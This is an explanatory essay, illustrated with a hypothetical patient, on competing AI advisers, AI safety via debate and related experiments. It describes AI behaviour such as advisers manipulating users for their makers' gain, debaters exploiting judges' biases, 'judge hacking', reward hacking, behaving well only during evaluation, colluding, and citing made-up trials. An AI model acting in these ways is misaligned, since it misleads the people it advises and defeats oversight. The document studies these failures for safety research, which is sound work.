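Suppose 30% of patients like Ruth need surgery and the rest do better by waiting. Ruth knows only this figure, so without advice she would wait and be right 70% of the time. An adviser can tell from her scans which group she belongs to, but its maker earns money from operations. The adviser recommends surgery to every patient who needs it and to three in seven of those who don't.

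Out of 100 patients, the adviser recommends surgery to 60, of whom 30 need it, and correctly tells the other 40 to wait. Ruth knows this, so she knows that a recommendation to operate is right half the time. Suppose that patients accept surgery when the odds are even. Then 60 patients have surgery, and 70 of the 100 make the right choice. If they had all ignored the adviser and waited, 70 would still have made the right choice, and none would have had surgery.

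In what economists call Bayesian persuasion, an adviser commits to a rule for what to say in each situation, and the listener knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from what she hears. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a version with many yes-or-no questions. The user wants to answer correctly, while the AI tries to get her to answer "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are unrelated, the user gains nothing from an AI that pursues its own aim perfectly, even though it knows every answer. If they are related, she may benefit, but she never gets more than one and a half times as many right as she would alone.

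### Earlier results on rival advisers

Whether a second adviser helps depends on what advisers can say and what they want. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) assumes that advisers can hide facts but cannot lie about them. A listener who knows what an adviser wants and what it could have shown her can then take its silence as a sign that the facts hurt its case, so she may not need a second adviser. A less sophisticated or less informed listener may fail to learn the truth even from several advisers. Competition helps her if the advisers' interests are opposed enough that, whatever the truth is, one of them wants her to know it.

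Often nobody can check what an adviser says. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyses this situation for a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even with opposite biases, the experts reveal everything they know only if they can also rebut each other.

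That result concerns a question with one dimension, such as how soon to operate. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proves that with more dimensions the decision-maker can usually learn the whole truth, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose Ruth must also decide how extensive the operation should be. One adviser wants it sooner than is good for her but doesn't mind how extensive it is. The other wants a bigger operation but doesn't mind when it happens. Ruth can ask the first only about the extent and the second only about the timing, so that neither has a stake in the question it answers. This works only if both advisers know the answers and Ruth knows how each is biased.

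Rivalry can also make advisers reveal less. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one lets patients find out whether its drug would work for them, its share drops to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%. If both do so, each sells to 34%. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies had acted as a cartel, they would have disclosed everything.

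The example changes if each company can also reveal how well the other's drug works, because each then gains by exposing its rival. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never leaves listeners less informed than collusion would, whatever the senders want, if and only if each sender, acting alone, can always bring about any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. A contract that forbade an AI adviser to comment on a competitor's recommendations could therefore do real harm.

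Their model assumes that no sender can drown out another with useless messages. This is doubtful for AI advisers, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. The model also assumes that getting information takes no resources. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* instead assumes that experts must spend resources to investigate. Each expert may then investigate less because another might do it, so a decision-maker can sometimes do better with one biased expert than with two, even if the two have opposite biases.

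### When the advisers' aims add up to the user's

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when several AI advisers, none of which shares the user's aims, can be as useful to her as one that does. The user chooses an action *a*, and the best choice depends on a fact about the world, *y*, that she doesn't fully know. Her utility *u*(*a*, *y*) measures how good the result is for her, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) measures how good it is for adviser *i*, or for the company behind it. The advisers all have the same information. Each commits to a rule for conducting its conversations. The user learns these rules, talks to the advisers and then acts.

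The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's. There must be weights *w*ᵢ that are zero or more and add up to 1, a constant *c* and a small error ε such that, for every action and every state of the world,

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the advisers' utilities, which gives the condition its name. The constant does not change which outcome the user prefers, because it adds the same amount to every outcome.

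Suppose Ruth needs a drug for her blood pressure, and either drug A or drug B will work, with equal chances. The maker of each drug offers an AI adviser that knows which one works. Ruth's utility is 1 if she takes the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each adviser's utility is the same as hers, plus 2 if she takes its maker's drug. (The paper keeps all utilities between 0 and 1, but the larger scale doesn't affect the result.)

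| Drug that works | Drug Ruth takes | Ruth | Adviser A | Adviser B | Advisers' average minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Each adviser would rather sell Ruth the wrong drug than have her take its rival's. But their biases cancel out, so the last column matches Ruth's utility exactly and ε is 0.

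Suppose both advisers keep quiet and Ruth takes drug A. On average, adviser A then gets 2.5 and adviser B gets 0.5. If B told her the truth, she would always take the right drug and B would get 2, so B has a reason to speak. Both keeping quiet is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, in which no adviser could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The same argument rules out every outcome that is bad for Ruth. Either adviser can get a utility of 2 by telling her everything, so in equilibrium each gets at least 2 and together they get at least 4. Their combined utility is always 2 plus twice hers, so it reaches 4 only if she always takes the right drug.

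The general proof follows the same steps. Let E_eq be an average in equilibrium and E_full an average when the user learns her best action. No adviser can gain by switching to full disclosure, so for every adviser

E_eq[*U*ᵢ] ≥ E_full[*U*ᵢ]

Multiplying each of these inequalities by the adviser's weight and adding them up gives the same inequality for the weighted average. That average is within ε of the user's utility on each side, apart from the constant, which cancels. Therefore

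E_eq[*u*] ≥ E_full[*u*] − 2ε

The first theorem is that if a perfectly aligned adviser could show the user her best action, then she does almost as well with the misaligned advisers in every equilibrium. The size of their biases doesn't matter. If adviser A cared ten times as much as B about sales, B would get ten times the weight.

The advisers do have to take account of one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the odds alone. The defence lawyer describes every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones in the same way. The judge's average utility is 5/3 out of a possible 2, and convicting everyone would do just as well. Ruth may therefore gain little from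 consulting several advisers if their makers designed them as though she would consult only one.

### A bias that the advisers share

In the earlier choice between surgery and waiting, two companies might both earn money from operations, so that each adviser's utility is Ruth's plus 2 if she has surgery. Every weighted average of the two utilities then includes the same bonus for surgery. Adding a constant cannot remove the bonus, because the bonus applies to only one of her options. Even if the weights need not add up to 1, the smallest possible ε is 0.5. The theorem then guarantees Ruth a utility of at least 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is no guarantee.

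The bad outcome can also last. Suppose both advisers follow the rule from the opening example and recommend surgery to the same 60 patients in every 100. Patients who know the rule will not accept more operations than this, so neither adviser can gain by changing its recommendations. Ruth is right 70% of the time, the same as with one adviser or none.

An adviser from an insurer that wanted to pay for fewer operations could restore the balance, but only if it were on the market and Ruth consulted it. A similar problem would arise with the two drug makers if Ruth might not need a drug, since both would rather she took one.

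### Two further guarantees

The first theorem requires that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to exactly the right action. The second needs only approximate knowledge, but it assumes that the user follows two habits. In each round she honestly reports how good she expects each action to be. At the end she chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is its expected utility, so a higher λ means that she picks the best-looking action more reliably. Her information and the advisers' must also be substitutes, meaning roughly that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Then

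E_eq[*u*] ≥ OPT − 2ε − estimation error − ln(*m*)/λ

OPT is the utility she would get if she knew everything that she and the advisers know between them, and *m* is the number of actions. The estimation error shrinks as the conversation gets longer, but the proven bound shrinks extremely slowly. With two actions and ε = 0, it takes more than 10¹⁹ rounds to bring the guaranteed loss below half of the utility scale. Real conversations could do far better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a conversation short enough for a patient to have.

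In the third theorem, the user tests all the advisers, works out how well she would do on average with each, and then uses only the best. Her utility in every equilibrium is again within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser could give her, but this theorem makes no assumption about how much such an adviser could teach her. If she were doing worse, any adviser could get her to choose it by behaving like a perfectly aligned one. In equilibrium no adviser gains by doing this, and her guarantee follows from that and the weighted average, as before.

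### Do real models meet the condition?

To test the condition, Collina and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to simulate a user. They instructed it to score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an ordinary person with common sense, then created 100 advisers by rewording the instructions. The best combination of advisers with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. The reduction was about 75% for films from MovieLens, where average human ratings represented the user.

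A simple average of the advisers did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser. This is consistent with the theorems, which allow any weights and do not require the user to know them. But it weakens one reason to expect the condition to hold, that developers may all aim at the user's utility and miss in random directions. If the film advisers had missed at random, the average of 100 should have been very accurate, so they probably shared a bias. Even with random misses, by the paper's formula, it would take about 335 independent advisers to get within 0.1 of the user's utility with 95% confidence for a problem with two actions and ten possible states of the world, and AI models' errors are far from independent.

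The third test used OpinionQA, a set of answers that real people and nine language models gave to American opinion surveys. On four survey panels, with 50 randomly chosen people from each, the best combination of models matched a person's answers more closely than the best single model did. Adding models generally reduced the error.

These tests measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error for any action in any state. One badly matched case, such as a rare disease, could make ε large even if the average were small. The tests also used models' scores and opinions to represent their aims, and none measured what AI companies want their users to do.

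Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in the third theorem, using small tables of utilities and up to six advisers. An adviser the user had not chosen switched to a new rule whenever doing so would attract her and benefit the adviser. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes equalled that minimum even when ε was above zero. Adding a second adviser usually raised her utility considerably. Because the advisers were tables of numbers, the simulation checks the mathematics and does not test how AI systems behave.

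### One model for many patients

An AI company usually has many users, who want different things. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), shows that a similar guarantee holds for every user if companies can tailor a model to each user and each company's utility splits into separate parts for separate users. If each company must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely.

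Suppose two patients need to know the same fact. One company wants the first patient to know it but cares more about keeping it from the second, and the other company wants the reverse. With tailored models, each company tells the patient it wants to inform, and both patients learn the fact. With a single public model, a company cannot tell one patient without telling the other, so both companies stay silent.

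Tailoring an adviser to each patient makes its advice harder to contest. An auditor who tests one version learns little about the others, and patients can't easily compare the advice they get.

The follow-up also allows companies to know different things. The guarantee then covers only information that every company in the balanced group has. If only one company ran the trial showing that surgery is dangerous for patients like Ruth, no rival can threaten to reveal the result. The guarantee may also be weaker for some people than for others. In the OpinionQA data, combinations of models consistently fitted very conservative respondents less well than other political groups.

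### What a deep gap does to the assumptions

The first theorem depends on each adviser expecting that a rival could tell Ruth the truth and that she would act on it. Under a deep gap, she may not recognise the truth when she hears it. Suppose adviser B shows her all its evidence that drug B is the right one, and adviser A replies with an equally fluent case for drug A. If she can't tell which of them is being honest, B has little reason to be honest.

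Ruth could tell the advisers apart if she knew what each would say in every situation. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn this indirectly, from how a product has responded to them and to others. This is plausible for driving directions, which people use every day and can check on arrival, but much less plausible for an operation Ruth will have at most once.

She must also draw the right conclusions from what she hears. In the opening example, patients knew that a recommendation to operate was right only half the time. If they had taken it at face value, the adviser could have recommended surgery to all 100 of them, and only 30 would have made the right choice, compared with 70 without an adviser. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for such unsophisticated listeners.

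The third theorem requires less understanding. Ruth only needs to know how well patients do with each adviser, which a hospital could measure for her, so this theorem is the most promising of the three under a deep gap. But the hospital would have to measure what she cares about, including her fear of living with the weak spot, and it would have too few cases to judge advice about rare conditions. A company could also make its adviser behave well only during the evaluation.

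If users choose advisers by how satisfied they feel, companies will compete to satisfy them. Oberman's model shows how rewarding an adviser for approval can lead it to encourage users to rely on it. Every company that earns more when people use its products more would have this incentive, so competition among them would not remove it.

The theorems also take the user's preferences as fixed. An adviser could satisfy the condition by changing Ruth's preferences instead of its own. After months of conversation with advisers that all favour surgery, she might come to value having the operation as much as they do. Then ε would be 0 and the guarantee would hold perfectly, but only relative to the preferences they had given her.

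Finally, the guarantees apply only in equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite proofs that, with several senders, finding even one sender's best response is computationally hard in general, so real companies may never reach an equilibrium. A company can also retrain its adviser after Ruth has chosen it, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that systems that change over time may need a different theory. Advisers that collude could also escape the guarantee, because an equilibrium rules out only gains that one adviser could make by itself.

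### A good outcome without a right to object

Even if every assumption held and Ruth got the right treatment, she might still be unable to contest the advice. The theorems concern how well she does on average, and they don't guarantee that anyone will hear her objection or correct an error. In the third theorem, she has already settled on one adviser by the time she makes her decision, so she has no second opinion. If that adviser used an old scan, its good average record does not help her get the mistake fixed.

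Her protection would also depend on a balance of interests she does not control. If the insurer withdrew its adviser, or the two drug makers merged, the condition could suddenly fail while the remaining advisers seemed as friendly as before. Still, she would be better off than Nora, who depends on Torvald's kindness. Competing advisers can treat Ruth well without being kind, because they would lose something by misleading her. Competition can therefore reduce each adviser's power over her, as Taylor argues it does with employers and shops, but somebody has to maintain it. A regulator could block a merger that removed an opposing interest, or require hospitals to offer advisers whose owners gain from different treatments.

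Competition could also make it easier for Ruth to challenge advice. She might never notice that her adviser used an old scan, but a rival that aimed to have her wait would have a reason to tell her. She could then take the objection to the first adviser or the hospital. Anyone can check the date of a scan, but if the rival's objection concerned the medical reasoning, she would need some way of finding out which adviser was right.

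## Debate between AI advisers before a human judge

When two advisers disagree about medical reasoning, Ruth could let them argue until they reach a point she can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game of this kind in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a scheme for safely getting advice from highly capable AI.

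### The game

Two AI systems each answer the same question, and their answers may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent and its opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim is true, two systems that play as well as possible should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question.

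A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous. Suppose system A gives a figure for the number of primes below a trillion, and system B disputes it. The judge could never count them all, so A must give the number in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If A's total is false, at least one of these two figures is also false, and B identifies which. A then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 splits, only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

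The general version comes from the theory of computational complexity. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be the judge's verdict on a question *q* after A says *x* and B replies *y*. A wins a perfectly played debate of this length if

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes

In words, A can say something that will convince the judge whatever B replies. A judge who hears only A can settle questions whose answers are easy to check given a proof. Each further reply extends the range of questions the judge can settle. If longer questions can have longer debates, that range includes all of the class PSPACE, the questions a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because the theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who applies a fixed rule without error.

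"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment without language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one false answer at the start.

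### A debate about the operation

Suppose A recommends surgery for Ruth and B recommends waiting. A says the weak spot in her artery grew by six millimetres last year and will probably burst. B replies that it may not have grown at all, because the two measurements came from different kinds of scan, and the kind used first tends to give lower figures. A insists that both were CT scans, so B directs Ruth to the top of the first report, where the scan is labelled "ultrasound".

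Ruth can check this herself without knowing how fast arteries weaken or reading any research, because the debaters have narrowed their disagreement to one word on a page.

A could have made this harder by admitting that the first scan was an ultrasound and arguing that the difference between the two methods is under a millimetre. Ruth can't judge that claim, so the debate would have to continue until it reached one she could.

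Her check shows only that A's argument about growth was bad, and there might be a better argument for surgery. In the original game, a debater that switches to a new argument loses, because Irving and colleagues assume that a strong debater would have used its best argument from the start. But real advisers sometimes defend the right answer badly. A medical recommendation may also combine many pieces of weak evidence, so that discrediting one of them changes little. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters say how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

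### A flaw that nobody can locate

The debate about prime numbers works only if B can tell which half of the count is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which B can't. Suppose A claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the claim is false, but the test does not reveal the factors. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, it would have to find a factor, and a widely used form of encryption relies on how hard that is.

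The same thing could happen with Ruth's artery. A argues for surgery in 100 steps, which run from the scan, through blood flow and the stress on the artery wall, to the chance of a rupture. The conclusion depends on every step, and one is wrong. B has seen how similar patients fared and is sure that the conclusion is false, but it can't find the faulty step. If Ruth gets a doctor to check one step at random, there is a 99% chance that it will be correct. She would need to have 50 steps checked for an even chance of finding the flaw.

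An honest argument can also have 100 steps, and a dishonest opponent can say it must contain a mistake somewhere. Ruth would hear much the same exchange in both cases. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments emerged naturally in 2020, when Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had people debate counterintuitive physics questions.

Requiring A to write out its entire argument in steps that people can check may not be feasible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation that is short for an AI system may need more of these steps than the system could ever produce.

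### Estimating instead of pointing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give B an easier job. A, the "prover", breaks its case into a few claims, and B, the "estimator", only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose estimate it predicts is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. This continues until they reach a single claim that a human can check. At each stage, the prover gains points if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it did not.

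Suppose the prover divides the 100 steps about Ruth's artery into ten blocks of ten. The estimator thinks that there is one flaw but has no idea where, so it gives each block a 90% chance of being sound. The prover picks a block and lists its ten steps, and the estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right. The prover now picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, the step will be right 99 times in 100, which earns 0.01 points each time, and wrong once, which costs 0.99. Its average gain is

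0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average score close to zero without vastly more computation. An honest prover can always earn a small positive score if its argument meets two conditions.

One condition is that the prover knows the right answer to every claim it might have to defend. The other is stability, which limits how much the conclusion can depend on small doubts about the claims. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared,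 so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. In the chain about Ruth's artery, one wrong step ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could make the conclusion certain to fail.

The procedure therefore rejects long, fragile arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid rewarding an AI system for a false answer. It is less clearly safe for Ruth, because if she needs surgery and the only argument for it is fragile, rejecting that argument could kill her.

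The theorem also covers only averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in any one debate. The honest prover's guaranteed score is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times it breaks a claim down, so with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3 it is only 1/256. Training might need hundreds of debates to detect such a small advantage. The estimator's computation can also grow exponentially with the number of claims in each stage. The proof that a good estimator exists requires the true answers, so it doesn't show developers how to train one. The July 2026 version corrects the original main theorem, which defined stability incorrectly.

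### Early experiments

Researchers usually test debate by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer while the judge questions it. They typically assign the system the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is like Ruth's conversation with a single adviser, except that her adviser is presumably right more often.

Early results conflicted, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge could not read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge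 Accuracy* (2024) lists possible reasons for the difference: the later debates ran until the judge chose to stop, the judge knew much less than the debaters, and the judge could ask them questions.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judges. They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with AI judges, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). On tasks without hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

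Debate seems to help when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal similarly concluded in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ruth's advisers easily meet this condition, but much of what they know is harder to show her than a quotation from a story, which a judge can check against the text.

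### People as judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in all. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. One pair was about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned it, and the false one was that the government had supported research into it and then decided it wasn't viable.

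Each participant chose a statement and gave a confidence rating. In the debate experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and answered again. In the consultancy experiment, they questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Participants were not allowed to look anything up. Someone who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

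| Procedure | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 38 were right at first and 53 at the end. Nineteen of the 54 who started out wrong corrected their answer (35%), and four of the 38 who started out right abandoned theirs (11%). After consultancy, people corrected 41% of their wrong answers but gave up 44% of their right ones, so they were about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one.

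Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68.

The benefit of debate is smaller than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and random changes of answer tend to move a score towards 50%. The same number of random changes would have added about four right answers. The gain was fifteen, so debate probably helped. But a score of 57.6% from 92 people is compatible with anything from about 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

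Accuracy improved the most, from 20% to 44%, among people who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a supersonic aircraft. They were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

The voting results come from 216 people, whom Carro and colleagues sorted into groups of three afterwards. The members of each group had read the same debate but voted separately, without seeing each other's answers. If three people are each right 58% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority will be right about 62% of the time, so simple arithmetic accounts for most of the gain over a single judge. In another experiment, people who had read a debate discussed it in small groups, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

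Judges who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. Among people who had read a debate in the main experiment or before a discussion, 61% were right. Among the 28% of them whose confidence was at least 85, 75% were right. A patient who still felt unsure after a debate would therefore have some reason to treat the question as unsettled and ask for another test.

This is encouraging, but the questions were much easier than Ruth's. Each concerned a single fact, and someone who remembered Concorde could have answered the one about supersonic flight. No outside experts checked the statements. Even with three judges and weighted votes, about one verdict in three was wrong, which would be a frightening error rate when deciding on an operation that kills one patient in ten.

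### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

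In other tests, the researchers instructed some AI judges to start from a true belief about the general topic and others from a false one. Going from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Requiring three copies of one model to agree on a verdict reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority tended to give in. In groups of three copies that did not have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while one who alone had a wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personalities, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A hospital that had one cheap model judge all its debates should not assume that the results from human judges would carry over.

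### Debaters that exploit the judge

A debate tests arguments only as well as its judge does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and choose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an early framing meant to influence how people read the rest. The side using the tactic was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, while the facts of the story stayed the same.

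On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Switching a tactic from one side to the other would therefore change the share of people choosing a given suspect by about 17 points, which is about as large as the improvement that Carro and colleagues found from debate. There were too few judges to show whether any single tactic worked by itself.

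Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a tactic. Those who could were less likely to believe that side, choosing it 48% of the time compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help, but the idea would be easy to test.

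Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might be less affected. But nobody tailored the tactics to the individual reader, as an adviser that had known Ruth for months could.

The order of speaking may matter too. Judges in this experiment were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the stories. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI judge favoured whoever spoke second. A sensible precaution is to have both debaters write each statement at the same time and to vary whose statement the judge sees first.

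The 2025 study also gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. On moral and other subjective questions, models won more often when they defended a view they already held. But when another AI model compared the arguments directly, it rated arguments against the debater's own view as better, especially in clarity and relevance. A reader who judged by polish could therefore favor the side the debater did not believe.

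### Training by debate

These weaknesses matter more when developers use verdicts to train the debaters, because a system rewarded for winning may learn any tactic that wins. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe, and lists sufficiently reliable human judgments among its key assumptions. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that dishonest debaters can win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, which they call "judge hacking", and suggested that a diverse jury might reduce the problem. The results for mixed panels of AI judges fit this suggestion, but those panels varied both models and personalities, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

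Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge made them more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), compared debate with ordinary training in which an AI model hands out the rewards. With debate, the trained model was less likely to win rewards without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. In one version of the judge's instructions, Kenton and colleagues warn that a debater may cite results that don't exist, and they tell the judge to reject a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. A similar rule would be useful for medical advisers, which could cite clinical trials that don't exist.

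### What a debate would give Ruth

In the original proposal, the judges assess debates while the developer is training the system, so Ruth would never see one. Afterwards, the system can simply give its answer. If the training succeeded, she would benefit from a more honest adviser. But she would have no more power to challenge it than before, and she would have to trust the developer's account of the training.

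In a live debate, Ruth's adviser would face an opponent that knew enough to notice an old scan or a missing treatment and had a reason to mention it. Ruth would not need to form the objection herself, which is the hardest part of contesting advice on an unfamiliar subject. She would also be the judge, so the adviser would not decide whether its own advice was sound.

However, the opponent would choose the objection, and it might not be the one she cares about. The debaters could spend all their turns on rupture rates while she was worrying about the months of recovery. She should therefore be able to interrupt, ask questions and add her own objections, and the debaters should have to answer. She can judge her own questions better than the medical ones, because hers depend on what she values.

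How the debaters get their sides also matters. If the hospital tells one of them to oppose whatever the adviser recommends, Ruth will hear a fluent case against good advice as well as bad, and she will learn nothing from the mere fact of an objection. Irving and colleagues avoid this by letting both systems choose their answers, so that two honest ones can agree. But in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that suited the judge described to them, even when it conflicted with their own earlier view. If Ruth's advisers know that she hopes to avoid surgery, both may recommend waiting. They should commit to an answer before they learn what she prefers.

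The debaters' similarity creates another difficulty. Irving and colleagues want them to be equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent could not refute. The easiest way to ensure equal strength is to use two copies of the same model, as Carro and colleagues did. The copies have opposed interests within the game, but they have the same blind spots. Two different models may share fewer of them, but one might win because it is better at debating rather than because it is right.

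Ruth's verdict also needs to have some effect. If she finds that the opponent was right about the ultrasound, the adviser should reconsider its recommendation using the correct measurements, and the hospital should check whether the same mistake affected other patients.

Ruth may still be unable to follow the point on which the debate ends. Irving and colleagues discuss a mathematical proof in which the debaters agree on three statements full of technical terms and dispute only whether a fourth follows from them. A careful reader could settle this by logic without knowing what the terms mean. Ruth might be able to check a medical argument in the same way, but she would be checking only the step that the debaters disputed. If both of them accepted a false premise about her artery, she would have no way to detect the error. She would also be unable to settle the dispute if the last claim was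 itself a matter of medical judgment.

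## Challenging an adviser through a representative when the person cannot follow the dispute

If a debate ends up depending on medical judgment, Ruth could ask someone more capable to handle it for her. In this contestation by proxy, a person challenges an adviser through a representative, human or AI. Rost's work on superintelligent government gives a reason to think that she would need a representative, and that even one might not be enough.

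### Why the checks might fail together

Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, which people keep the formal power to override. Rost sets six requirements for it. Its authority must be legitimate and its conduct accountable. People must be able to correct it or shut it down, and to contest what it does, so that it doesn't dominate them. Its role must stay within limits, and the rest of government must survive if it breaks down. The part of the argument that matters most for advisers concerns legitimacy, accountability and domination:

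1. Power is legitimate only if the people under it can assess the reasons for its decisions. It is accountable only if some body can evaluate how well its holder performs. It avoids dominating people only if they can effectively contest what its holder does.
2. Each of these depends on an ability to evaluate the stronger party independently.
3. A radical gap in capability removes that ability.
4. Legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination therefore fail together.

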